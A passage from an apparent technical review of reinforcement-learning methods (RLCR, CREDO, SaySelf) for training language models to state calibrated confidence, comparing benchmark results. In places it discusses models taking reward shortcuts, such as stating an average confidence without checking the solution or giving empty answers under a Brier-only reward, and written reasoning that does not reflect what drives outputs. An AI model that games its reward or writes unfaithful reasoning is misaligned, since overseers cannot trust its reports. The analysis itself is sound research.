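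Siegert calls a forecast useful only if its Brier score is below the base uncertainty, which means that resolution exceeds reliability. The mathematics-trained RLCR model narrowly fails this test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It gets 89.6% of them right and has a Brier score of 0.10, while stating a confidence of 0.896 for every answer would score 0.093. Its AUROC is 0.63, so its stated confidence carries some information about which answers are right, but miscalibration raises the Brier score by more than this information lowers it.

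A model in training therefore gains most, and most easily, by lowering its stated confidence to a sensible average, which doesn't require examining the solution. Careful analysis could help only with the small gain that remains.

### One advantage for every token

The size of the gain is one problem, and another is credit assignment, which means identifying the words responsible for the gain. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, so the solution, the analysis and the confidence number all become more or less probable together.

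Here is an invented group of four responses to one question. Their average reward is 0.21. RLCR doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each response's advantage is its reward minus 0.21.

| Answer | Analysis | Stated confidence | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Generic | 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.78 |
| Right | Doubts a step that is correct | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.54 |
| Wrong | Finds the faulty step | 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.30 |
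| Wrong | Generic | 0.9 | −0.81 | −1.02 |

Training makes the only analysis that identifies a real fault less probable because it follows a wrong answer, and makes the false alarm more probable because it follows a correct one.

Over enough samples, this unfairness cancels out, because the answer is already right or wrong when the analysis begins, and every analysis that could follow a given wrong solution gets the same deduction. The analysis's effect on the confidence number doesn't cancel out. In the table, the response with the accurate analysis still scores 0.72 higher than the other wrong one.

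But the cancellation takes many samples, and RLCR draws only one analysis for each solution. If the model states 0.7 every time, right answers earn 0.91 and wrong ones −0.49, a gap of 1.4 that is unrelated to the analysis. The check in the earlier example added only 0.072 to the reward on average. The training algorithm has to detect that difference among variations about twenty times as large, and it then spreads the credit evenly over every word of the response, relevant or not.

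*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives tokens different weights, but the reward for the whole response still decides whether they become more or less probable. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Ma, Wen and colleagues apply one reward to the reasoning tokens and another to the confidence tokens, and block each reward from affecting the other part. They argue that in an overconfident model, the change that most improves accuracy works against the change that most improves calibration. They report accuracy 4.3% higher than RLCR's across five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B.

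That can be true even though accuracy and calibration don't compete in the theorem behind RLCR. The theorem is about where the highest reward lies, while Ma and colleagues describe how training moves toward it. Their confidence reward still depends only on the stated confidence number.

Some evidence from another task indicates that it matters which parts of the reasoning receive credit. *AnchorCredit* (2026) trains models to extract product attributes such as weight and dimensions, with a separate reward for each attribute. The error on weight was 30.9% with ordinary GRPO, 30.8% when each attribute's credit was assigned only to the output value, and 25.3% when it was assigned to reasoning sentences. Extracting a weight is very different from judging a proof, and the comparison measures the accuracy of the values, not the quality of the sentences. Still, it suggests that training only the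 final number may make poor use of the reasoning before it.

### Training only the analysis and the number

Damani and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to isolating the analysis. They trained the finished RLVR model for HotpotQA further, with only the Brier penalty as the reward. They applied this training only to the analysis and confidence tokens, leaving out the reasoning and answer tokens, so the model couldn't score well by learning to give bad answers.

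The resulting number was much worse than RLCR's at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 against 0.69. Accuracy held at 62.0%, and ECE fell to 0.08, which is much better calibration than RLVR's. But the model had learned almost nothing beyond its approximate overall accuracy, since its Brier score of 0.24 is what it would get by writing 0.62 every time.

This result may mean that training the analysis by itself doesn't work, but the variant also started from a different model. RLCR started from the base model, while the variant started from one that RLVR had already trained. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLVR may have made the model's responses less varied, which would leave fewer distinct responses for further reinforcement learning to select from. They also suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge answers may help each other when they happen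 together. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed the starting model and the trained tokens at the same time.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) also kept the answers fixed and used a Brier reward to train only a short reflection and a confidence number, but it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not gone through RLVR for this task. On trivia questions, the AUROC rose to 0.83, from 0.66 for the untrained model with the same kind of prompt. So training only the reflection and the number can teach a model to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. This makes the starting model a more plausible explanation for the RLCR variant's result, although the questions, the prompts and the method of updating the weights also differed. The reported results of both experiments cover the confidence numbers, but not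 whether the written passages became more specific.

### A target from many sampled answers

The main proposal of Jenane and colleagues replaces the outcome, right or wrong, with a finer target. Before training, they have the model answer each question several times. They convert the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compute how widely these spread. The measure is the von Neumann entropy, which is 0 if all the answers mean the same and rises as they diverge. A further step, called Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts this spread into a probability of being wrong, using questions with known answers. The model then learns to state that probability. If u is the chance of error that it states and t is the target, the reward is

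R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

Any stated confidence within 0.05 of the target gets the full reward of 0.95. Scoring by the plain difference between the two is safe here because the target is already a probability. When the target is 0 or 1, this scoring encourages exaggeration.

The new target produced much better calibrated confidence scores than the Brier reward. ECE was 0.07 compared with 0.16 on the trivia questions, and 0.03 compared with 0.33 on GSM8K, which was out of distribution. But the scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.82 compared with 0.83 on trivia, and 0.67 for both on GSM8K.

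This is to be expected, because every answer to a question shares the same target. If a model sampled 63, 71, 76 and 91 for the film-club problem, the target would indicate high uncertainty, and a correct solution ending in 63 would get the same target as the one that skipped two subtractions. The model can match that target just by recognizing that the question is hard. Ma and colleagues similarly use the share of right answers in a group of responses as part of their target, because it is less noisy than a single outcome, but they also keep the single outcome. A target for the whole question gives the model even less reason to look for the fault in a particular solution.

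Jenane and colleagues write that rewarding the confidence number "implicitly" encourages a useful reasoning trace. They prompt the model for one or two sentences on why its answer might be right or wrong. A trace that improves the number would increase the reward, but so would any other source of the same information.

### From the reward to generic text

None of these training experiments measured how specific the analyses were, so the link between these facts and generic analyses is an inference. The simplest version is that a model already tends to write general caveats before this training, and a reward that doesn't depend on the wording doesn't change that tendency.

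The reward doesn't score the text of the analysis, which can explain why training fails to correct a generic one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because RLCR uses the same reward on factual questions, where the printed analyses do name the missing fact. Something else must determine how generic the text is to begin with, such as the instructions or how hard the fault is to find.

The reward also slightly favors specific analyses on mathematics. On Big-Math, the classifier's Brier score is 0.02 lower than RLCR's at the same accuracy. An analysis that caught the errors the classifier detects, and lowered the stated confidence accordingly, would raise the model's reward by about that much per answer. Training did not produce this improvement. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already sometimes writes. If step-specific analyses are rare, and ones that improve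 the stated confidence are rarer still, a gain of 0.02 is easily obscured by the much larger differences in reward between right and wrong answers. This would also explain why Damani and colleagues used written examples to get more specific analyses.

On HotpotQA, responses grew longer during training, which the researchers attribute to better reasoning about uncertainty. Training therefore probably does change the text, but the published curves show only reward and length, not content. Counting the step-specific analyses at several points during a training run on mathematics would show whether the reward gradually makes them more common, makes them rarer or has no effect.

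## Whether the confidence number depends on the written analysis

A better analysis earns more reward only by improving the confidence number that follows it. If a model can work out an equally good number from its solution alone, training would do little to make the analysis specific. Damani and colleagues ran three relevant tests: they removed the analysis, trained classifiers to judge answers with and without it, and had the model write several analyses of the same answer. All three tests used models trained on HotpotQA, where the printed analyses often name a missing fact, and not the mathematics-trained models, whose analyses the researchers called generic.

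### Removing the analysis

For the removal test, the researchers instructed the finished RLCR model to write only its reasoning, answer and confidence. They also gave the RLVR model RLCR's longer instructions, so that it would write an analysis before its confidence number. Neither model got any further training.

| Model | Analysis | HotpotQA: ECE | Brier score | Tokens | Six other sets: ECE | Brier score | Tokens |
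|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | No | 0.37 | 0.37 | 92 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 142 |
| RLVR | Yes | 0.34 | 0.35 | 224 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 221 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.23 | 113 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 179 |
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 300 |

Accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points. RLCR beats RLVR by 0.16 in Brier score on HotpotQA, and still by 0.14 when the model writes no analysis. Asking the RLVR model for an analysis lowers its Brier score by only 0.02. Damani and colleagues conclude that the reward matters much more than the prompt, and that the version without an analysis is a reasonable choice when cost matters because it uses less than half as many tokens.

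But a constant confidence would achieve nearly all of that 0.14. Without its analysis, the RLCR model has a Brier score of 0.23, hardly better than the 0.236 it would get by always stating its average accuracy. With the analysis, it scores 0.21. So the analysis contributes little to the total improvement but may account for most of the model's advantage over a constant confidence. It is unclear how. An ECE of 0.09 adds at least 0.09², or about 0.008, to the Brier score, so some of the loss without the analysis comes from miscalibration. The rest could come from more miscalibration or worse discrimination, but the researchers give no AUROC for these variants.

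The results on unfamiliar questions support the same conclusion. With its written analysis, RLCR beats the separate classifier, which has a Brier score of 0.27 and an ECE of 0.24 on these questions. Without the analysis, RLCR loses almost all of that advantage. Damani and colleagues suggested three possible reasons why RLCR carries over better to new kinds of question: the written reasoning about uncertainty, the need to keep adjusting confidence as accuracy improves during training, and the use of one network for both solving and judging. Removing the analysis removes only the first of these, so the result somewhat favors that explanation.

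The result would be firmer if the model had also been trained to work without an analysis. In training, the RLCR model always wrote an analysis before its number, so some of the damage from removing it at test time may come from the unfamiliar format. The analysis also gives the model over a hundred extra tokens of computation before it gives a number, and text of the same length with no useful content might help too. On the other hand, the model can still express doubts in its reasoning, as it did about Jacques Sernas's nationality, so removing the analysis doesn't remove all the written uncertainty.

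The RLVR comparison is also confounded, because the confidence prompt changed along with the text. That model's usual prompt uses a scale from 0 to 100, while RLCR's instructions use a scale from 0 to 1.

A model can learn calibrated numbers without writing an analysis. The RLCR model did so in the toy task of predicting the next draw, where the researchers left out the uncertainty reasoning for simplicity. But that task only requires counting a few draws, and the right confidence follows almost directly from the counts.

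### Classifiers that read the analysis

The removal test can't distinguish an analysis that contains useful information from one that just gives the model more room to compute. The classifier test checks for useful information. Damani and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier to predict whether an answer to a HotpotQA question was right. One took the RLVR model's responses as input, which contain no analysis. The other took the RLCR model's responses, including the analysis but not the final confidence number. They trained both kinds at 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

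At the two smaller sizes, the classifiers that read analyses had better Brier scores and ECE than those that didn't. At 7 billion parameters, both did about equally well. Damani and colleagues infer that a large enough classifier can find the signs of error in the solution itself, while a small one benefits from an analysis that states them explicitly.

The RLCR model that wrote the analyses has 7 billion parameters, the same as the classifier. If the classifier learns little from an analysis that it couldn't get from the solution, the RLCR model may not need the analysis to set its confidence either. This is the most direct support for the idea that the analysis is dispensable, but it is still indirect, because a classifier trained only to judge answers may extract more from a solution than a model that also has to produce them. That happens on mathematics, where the classifier's AUROC is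 well above RLCR's.

The advantage of the small classifiers is also hard to interpret. The two kinds of classifier read responses from different models, so the solutions differed as well as the analyses. Removing the final number also doesn't remove every statement of confidence. The Sernas analysis ends by describing confidence in the answer as "relatively low", and a small classifier could learn to rely on phrases like that without using any of the reasons. In the film-club problem, which comes from the mathematics-trained model, the analysis states a confidence of 0.6 before the model repeats it as the final number. The final number in such a response does depend on the analysis, but only because the model has already chosen it there.

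### Writing the analysis again

If the confidence number depends on the content of the analysis, different analyses of the same answer should lead to different numbers. Damani and colleagues kept a solution and its answer fixed and had the HotpotQA-trained model write several new analyses, each with a new number (16 in the more detailed version). The standard deviation of these numbers was low for most questions across seven datasets. The numbers varied noticeably more when the model answered each question 16 times from scratch, with new solutions and sometimes new answers. The solution therefore determines much of the number, though the researchers still describe the spread for a fixed solution as "non-trivial".

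The confidence number can depend on the written analysis and still hardly change from one analysis to the next. For example, sixteen analyses of the Sernas answer would probably all mention that the text doesn't give his nationality, and the number could depend entirely on that observation.

Nor does a spread show that the analysis matters, because the model also draws the number itself at random. If z stands for the analysis and q for the number, the total variance is

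Var(q) = Var(E[q | z]) + E[Var(q | z)]

The resampling test measures only the sum of two sources of variance in the confidence number. The first is differences between analyses. The second is the variance that would remain if the model kept one analysis and generated only the number again.

Some evidence suggests that the second term matters. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with several methods, including RLCR. For each response, they compared the number the model had written with the average implied by its probabilities for each digit at that position. Using the average raised RLCR's AUROC from 0.831 to 0.852 with the written analysis unchanged. For a model trained only for correctness, it raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864. Sampling a single number had therefore lost some of the information in the model's output probabilities.

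Fan and colleagues also give a formula for what this randomness costs. For any target t,

average of (q − t)² = (average q − t)² + Var(q)

If a model states 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half for the same question, the variance is 0.01, and its Brier score is 0.01 worse than if it always stated 0.7. Averaging the numbers from K separate analyses divides this loss by K. When Damani and colleagues averaged them, the Brier score improved only modestly, which confirms that the variance was small on most questions. A loss of 0.01 would still matter, however, compared with the 0.025 by which RLCR beats a constant number on HotpotQA.

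A sharper test would replace the analysis with one the model would not have written. In the film-club problem, one could keep the answer of 71 and insert the true objection that the trio's films are still counted three times, then replace it with a false objection in the same tone, that the subtraction of 20 is wrong. If only the true objection lowered the number, the model would be using the content. If both lowered it equally, the model would be responding to the criticism without checking it. If neither did, the number would not depend on the analysis. Resampling can't separate these cases because the model's own analyses are too similar.

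### What the model has before it starts the analysis

Damani and colleagues report baselines for mathematics that give some idea of how good a confidence number can be without any written analysis. One is a linear probe, a single weighted sum of the activations in the RLVR model's last layer, fitted to predict whether the answer is right. Another is the average probability the RLVR model gave to the tokens of its answer. Both can be computed as soon as the answer is complete.

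| Source of the confidence | AUROC on HotpotQA | AUROC on Big-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the RLVR model | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the answer tokens | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| RLCR's stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.73 |

(Each column uses models trained on that kind of question, and the margins of error are about 0.03 to 0.04.)

On Big-Math, RLCR's stated confidence separates right from wrong answers about as well as the linear probe does. On HotpotQA, the probe is nearly useless, but the probability of the answer tokens does as well as RLCR. Both are simple signals that exist before the analysis is written, so an analysis isn't necessary for a confidence number of that quality, though these results don't show that RLCR models use the signals. An analysis may be necessary for a better number. The model with the supervised warm-up, which wrote the step-specific analysis of the film-club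 problem, has an AUROC of 0.79 on Big-Math.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, examined a model's internals to see what calibration training changes. They trained on factual questions with the RLCR reward, written in slightly different notation. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy stayed about the same. Always stating the average accuracy would have given a Brier score of about 0.23, so the model learned a good deal more than to state a suitable average.

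To trace the confidence number through the model's layers, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer. At the position where the model writes its confidence, they grouped the digits into low, middle and high. Before training, most of the probability ended up on the high digits for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted probability to the low digits for many of the wrong answers, and confidence in the right answers became less extreme.

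They then measured how much training had changed the model's predictions at each token. The predictions changed most at the confidence digit and little at the reasoning tokens and the fixed labels around the number. Finally, they used centered kernel alignment to compare the activations at the confidence position before and after training. This measure of similarity is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry, and it stayed close to 1 in every layer. When they instead trained the model to mark doubtful points during its reasoning, the measure fell steadily in the late layers, which shows that it can detect a change.

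Guo and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already contains a weak confidence signal and that training improves how the model turns this signal into a number. This fits the earlier finding, from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, that a representation of confidence forms just after the answer. If training mainly affects this last step, it can make the number match accuracy more closely without much changing the text before it.

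Reinforcement learning did more than rescale the model's confidences. Guo and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which adjusts all of the untrained model's confidences by one formula. This lowered ECE from 0.357 to 0.185, but 69% of wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5. Reinforcement learning lowered ECE to 0.036 and that share to 3%. Training must therefore have changed which answers get a low number, using information that the untrained model's stated confidence did not reflect.

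It is less certain how much of the written reasoning this leaves unchanged. Each reasoning token changes little, but there are so many that they account for most of the total change. In the paper's analysis of errors, the share of wrong answers classed as openly uncertain rose from 7.6% to 65.1% after training. Guo and colleagues define this class in one place by a stated confidence of at most 0.5, but elsewhere they say that a language model judged the reasoning text and ignored the number. If the classification relied on that judgment, the text of the wrong answers changed a great deal. They also call some of their internal evidence suggestive, and they did not study mathematics.

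### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led the model to its output. Damani and colleagues ran their classifier test because of doubts about whether such reasoning is faithful. They cite Chen, Benton and colleagues' *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) as evidence that models can write reasoning that has no influence on their final answers. An uncertainty analysis could likewise have no influence on the confidence number.

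Damani and colleagues cite Yoon, Seo and colleagues' *Reasoning models better express their confidence* (2025) for the finding that slow thinking can improve a reasoning model's calibration, and they interpret their own removal test as consistent with this. They also cite Mei and colleagues' *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) for two contrasting findings, that introspection can improve calibration and that models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply.

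These findings are compatible, because reasoning can be useful without being faithful. The extra computation or a doubtful tone may improve the confidence number even if the stated reasons have no influence. The removal test shows that having an analysis helps somewhat on factual questions, but it doesn't show that the particular reasons in the analysis help. Training would favor specific reasons only if the reasons themselves improved the number.

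### CREDO: reading the confidence directly

Fan and colleagues argue that the weak point of methods like RLCR is the written number. Because the model draws it at random as text, training can only reward or penalize the number it happened to draw. In practice the numbers also collapse to a few values, so that many right and wrong answers share the same one. Their alternative, called CREDO (short for "confidence readout"), keeps the solution and the written analysis but replaces the number. At the place where the number would go, the model chooses between two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. A program ignores the choice and takes the relative probability of the two as the confidence:

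c = P(high) ÷ (P(high) + P(low))

If the model gives the high token a probability of 0.04 and the low token 0.01, the confidence c is 0.8. Since c is a smooth function of the model's weights, training can adjust it directly by minimizing its squared distance to a target. The target is halfway between the outcome for this answer and the average accuracy of the group. If two of eight answers are right, the target is 0.625 for a right answer and 0.125 for a wrong one. Like the target that Ma and colleagues use, it depends partly on how hard the question is, and not only on the particular solution.

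Two other parts of the method use the same readout. The analysis tokens get their own reward, 1 − (t − c)², where t is the target and c is the confidence, so the model is still rewarded for writing an analysis that leads to a confidence closer to the target. The answer tokens get more weight in training when the outcome differs sharply from the confidence, on the grounds that the model can learn more from surprising results.

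On seven mathematics sets, averaged over three training runs with Qwen3-8B, CREDO did better than the methods with a written number:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 0.204 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 0.171 |
| Ma and colleagues' method | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 0.198 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 0.086 |

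The finer scale helps in deciding which answers to accept. On mathematics, RLCR's numbers allowed 15 different cutoffs, while CREDO's allowed 372. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, CREDO got 98.6% right and RLCR got 95.2%.

Fan and colleagues' test of CREDO is the only one of these removal tests in which the model was also trained without the analysis. It covers mathematics and code, but each result comes from a single run.

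| CREDO variant | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, with analysis | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 | 0.088 |
| Mathematics, without | 70.9% | 0.096 | 0.902 | 0.107 |
| Code, with analysis | 61.4% | 0.052 | 0.869 | 0.117 |
| Code, without | 58.7% | 0.048 | 0.868 | 0.117 |

On code, removing the analysis didn't affect the quality of the confidence. On mathematics, ECE stayed the same but discrimination was slightly worse. The largest loss was in accuracy, and Fan and colleagues suggest that reasoning about confidence improves the model's answers. The analysis comes after the answer and can't change it, so any such benefit must come through training.

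The worse results on mathematics may not be due to removing the analysis. Keeping the analysis but raising the weight of the calibration loss from 0.03 to 0.05 gave nearly the same accuracy (70.8%), AUROC (0.910) and Brier score (0.107) as removing it. Because the method is so sensitive to its settings, one run isn't enough to show what the text contributes.

Two further experiments suggest that a model can learn to give good confidence estimates more easily through the readout than through the text. When Fan and colleagues stopped training the readout directly but kept rewarding the analysis, ECE on mathematics rose from 0.094 to 0.241. They also took a model trained only for correctness, which had never been rewarded for writing anything useful about its confidence, and added a small separate output that learned to predict whether each answer was right. This setup reached an ECE of 0.106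 and an AUROC of 0.902, compared with an AUROC of 0.837 for RLCR in the same series of runs.

CREDO instructs the model to identify "specific steps that could be wrong or ambiguous", but it reports results only for answers and confidence. A model trained this way can improve its confidence estimates by changing how it reads its own solution, without changing the written analysis. The analysis is therefore under even less training pressure than in RLCR, where the model at least has to reach its number through written analysis.

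That may not matter for a system that only has to decide whether to accept an answer. The program that runs the model needs access to the two token probabilities, which don't appear in the response, but it can display the result as an ordinary percentage. Dropping the analysis as well would save tokens and, based on the evidence from code, might not worsen calibration. But the reader would no longer learn what is doubtful, such as the two additions flagged in the film-club problem.

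## Teaching step-by-step checking with written examples

The simplest way to get a step-specific analysis is to ask for one. In their long instructions for HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues told the model to point out where its thinking could be wrong or its steps ambiguous, to mention other approaches that might lead to different answers, and not to suggest fixes. One guideline was "do not make generic statements, be as specific about uncertainties as possible". The long instructions brought no additional benefit on mathematics.

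These instructions call for specific doubts, but they don't require the model to go back through the solution in order or give it any other procedure for finding a fault. The model can comply by quoting a phrase from the problem and calling it unclear, and the guidelines list ambiguity in the question as a legitimate source of uncertainty. They also allow the model to write that it can't spot any more uncertainties.

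Prompting has had mixed results elsewhere too. *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prompted four models to reassess the question, their own reasoning and any logical gaps, and then to revise their confidence, up to five times. ECE and AUROC improved slightly on average for mathematics, but both got worse for factual questions. Over repeated rounds, Llama grew less confident and Qwen grew more confident. None of these models had calibration training, so the result doesn't rule out that an instruction works better when combined with a reward.

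### The supervised warm-up

Damani and colleagues had the untrained base model solve 500 problems, then had DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, write an analysis of each solution. They trained the base model to reproduce its own reasoning and answer followed by DeepSeek-R1's analysis. After this warm-up, they ran RLCR as before.

DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, is instructed to do a different task from the student's. It has to verify step by step whether the solution is correct, in at least 300 characters (about 50 words), without solving the problem itself. It writes in the first person, as if checking its own solution. The instructions don't mention generic statements, but a teacher that comments on each step can hardly avoid naming steps.

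The teacher gave no confidence numbers, so the model had to learn from the reward alone what confidence to state after each kind of analysis. The instructions also don't include the reference answer, and Damani and colleagues don't mention filtering the analyses, so some of the 500 may approve a wrong solution or object to a right one. The base model solves 48% of held-out Big-Math problems. If the 500 were of similar difficulty, about half of the examples checked a wrong solution.

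### Better sorting on mathematics

The warm-up improved the stated confidence on all three mathematics test sets, mainly by separating right answers from wrong ones more sharply.

| Test set | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | RLCR | 68.7% | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| | Warm-up + RLCR | 70.5% | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| MATH-500 | RLCR | 59.8% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
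| | Warm-up + RLCR | 55.8% | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| GSM8K | RLCR | 89.6% | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| | Warm-up + RLCR | 90.4% | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Average | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| | Warm-up + RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The effect is clearest on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. ECE rose from 0.12 to 0.16, meaning that stated confidence matched accuracy less well, but the Brier score still fell because the model got much better at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. Plain RLCR's Brier score is only 0.01 better than that of a constant confidence, while the warm-up model's is nearly 0.06 better.

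The warm-up model's average AUROC of 0.78 also matches that of the separate classifier, while plain RLCR scores 0.11 lower. The gain on MATH-500 is well beyond the margins of error for AUROC on single test sets, which are about 0.03 to 0.05. However, these margins reflect only the choice of test questions, not how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

### Random numbers as answers

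On the five out-of-distribution sets, the warm-up lowered ECE from 0.25 to 0.18 but also lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. Accuracy fell most on two multiple-choice sets, from 90.1% to 77.6% on CommonsenseQA and from 43.3% to 32.6% on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions.

Damani and colleagues first suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a model had learned before. But when they read the outputs, they found that the model often reached the correct answer in its reasoning and then put a seemingly random number between the answer markers. Every problem in the mathematics training set has a numerical answer, so the model had apparently learned to put a number there for any question. They added two sentences to the instructions, telling the model to be careful with the answer markers and not to put arbitrary numbers there when the question isn't about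 mathematics.

| Out-of-distribution average | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Warm-up + RLCR | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Warm-up + RLCR, added instruction | 49.8% | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

An instruction can't restore knowledge that training has erased, so most of the lost accuracy must have come from the formatting fault. Damani and colleagues attribute the fault to long reinforcement learning on mathematics, and suggest that more varied training data, or a penalty for drifting from the starting model, would prevent it. But they found the fault only in the warm-up model, even though the plain RLCR model trained on the same problems. The warm-up must have contributed, perhaps because it showed the model 500 more solutions with a number between those markers.

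The added instruction also shrank the warm-up's lead over RLCR in AUROC on these questions from 0.06 to 0.02. One possible reason is that the fault had produced errors that were easy to recognize, such as answering a question about someone's nationality with a number. A model has good reason to give such answers low confidence, so having many of them makes it look better at spotting its mistakes. On mathematics, the same instruction lowered AUROC from 0.78 to 0.75, still well above plain RLCR's 0.67. The warm-up therefore seems to help substantially on mathematics but only slightly elsewhere.

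### Did the better analyses cause the better numbers?

Damani and colleagues think the warm-up model is probably better calibrated because it learned to reason more effectively about its uncertainty. This is plausible, since a check that catches errors would improve sorting in particular, which is what improved. But they didn't score how specific either model's analyses were, and no run used a warm-up with generic analyses. The evidence that the text improved is their own reading and the printed film-club example. The separate classifier sorts answers equally well without reading any analysis.

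The warm-up also changed several other things. It taught the model to write a long check of its work, and the extra reasoning may help regardless of its content, as the findings of Yoon and colleagues on slow thinking suggest. It also passed on a stronger model's judgment of 500 solutions, because an analysis effectively labels a solution right if it approves every step and wrong if it calls a step problematic. The student could learn which solutions tend to be criticized and state lower confidence in them, even if the criticism it writes is mistaken. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that even a supervised phase that trains confidence numbers rather than analyses improves RLCR's calibration and discrimination.

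The numbers could also influence the text. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained small models to state their confidence. For each problem in GSM8K, they sampled ten solutions and used the share that were correct as the target confidence. The training loss covered only the confidence tokens, not the reasoning or the answer. Self-checking, as judged by GPT-4.1, still rose from under 1.5% of Llama-3.2-3B's responses to 20%, and was most common where the stated confidence was low. Over the same training, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81 and ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.06.

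Jang and colleagues strengthened this evidence with a control run that assigned the target numbers at random. The responses were about 49 tokens shorter than with correct targets, which removes most of the 62 tokens that training had added. So the longer reasoning depended on informative numbers, not just on practice with the format. In this experiment, the text improved along with the numbers, even though nobody had trained the text.

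This also limits the argument that a signal attached only to the number will leave the words unchanged. The same weights produce both, so training on the number can also change the words. But the self-checks (phrases such as "recalculate") appeared before the answer, not in an analysis after it, and plain RLCR on mathematics left the analyses generic.

To test whether the specific content of DeepSeek-R1's analyses matters, researchers could run several warm-ups on the same 500 solutions. One would keep the analyses, another would replace them with generic cautions of the same length, and a third would attach each analysis to the wrong solution. A fourth would replace each analysis with the single word "correct" or "incorrect". After identical reinforcement learning, the researchers would compare AUROC and have judges mark which analyses name a real fault. If the generic cautions worked as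 well as the real analyses, the specific content would not be the cause.

### SaySelf: doubts from disagreeing samples

An earlier method, *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), came closer to such a test by training with and without the written reasons. The method trained Mistral-7B to answer factual questions, explain what it was unsure of, and state a confidence from 1 to 10. The examples of doubt came from inconsistencies among the model's own responses.

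The model answered each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions 100 times. A program grouped answers with similar meaning and kept one from each group. GPT-4 then compared the correct answer with the incorrect ones and summarized, in one to three sentences, why the model was uncertain. It had to write in the first person, without mentioning that there had been several answers or which of them was right. The target confidence was the share of the 100 answers that fell in the correct answer's group.

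GPT-4's instructions include the question of which actor is married to the actress who starred in *Sky High*. The correct actress, Kelly Preston, was named in 6% of the samples, while Kristen Bell was named in 33% and Kelly Clarkson in 17%. The example summary expresses uncertainty about the actress and gives Bell as the more likely alternative. A student model trained on such summaries learns to name the facts it might have confused, even though at test time it writes only one answer and has no other samples to compare.

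Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

R = 1 − 2(correct − c)²

where c is the confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is the Brier penalty without a separate payment for being right, the kind of reward that led Damani and colleagues' model to give empty answers. In SaySelf it did little harm. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 37.1% without the reinforcement learning and 35.9% with it.

Leaving the written reasons out of the supervised examples made discrimination much worse, lowering average AUROC across six test sets from 0.67 to 0.48. This gap may overstate how much training on written reasons improves the confidence number, because something apparently went wrong when the model trained on numbers alone. Its AUROC of 0.48 is worse than random guessing and worse than the 0.58 of a variant whose supervised examples had neither reasons nor confidence numbers. One possible cause is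 that Xu and colleagues only kept questions with at least one correct sample and always used a correct answer as the target, so the supervised examples never paired a low number with a wrong answer. The comparison also can't show whether specific reasons work better than generic ones, because it removes the text altogether.

(Their ECE figures, such as 0.36 on HotpotQA, are not comparable with RLCR's. Xu and colleagues average the plain difference between each confidence and its outcome without grouping the answers, so even honest numbers between 0 and 1 score badly.)

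SaySelf is also one of the few papers to score the written reasons. For 100 questions from each test set, GPT-4 read a new batch of sampled answers and rated how well the reasons captured the disagreement among them. SaySelf's reasons averaged 7.7 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the untrained model when asked for its reasons, and scored highest on five of the six sets. Two doctoral students also rated 200 cases, and their ratings agreed closely with GPT-4's (a rank correlation of 0.89). However, GPT-4 had written the training examples, so it may have rated text in that style more highly. The ratings also apply to the question as a whole, so they don't test whether the reasons identify a fault in the answer the model gave, or whether they influenced its stated confidence.

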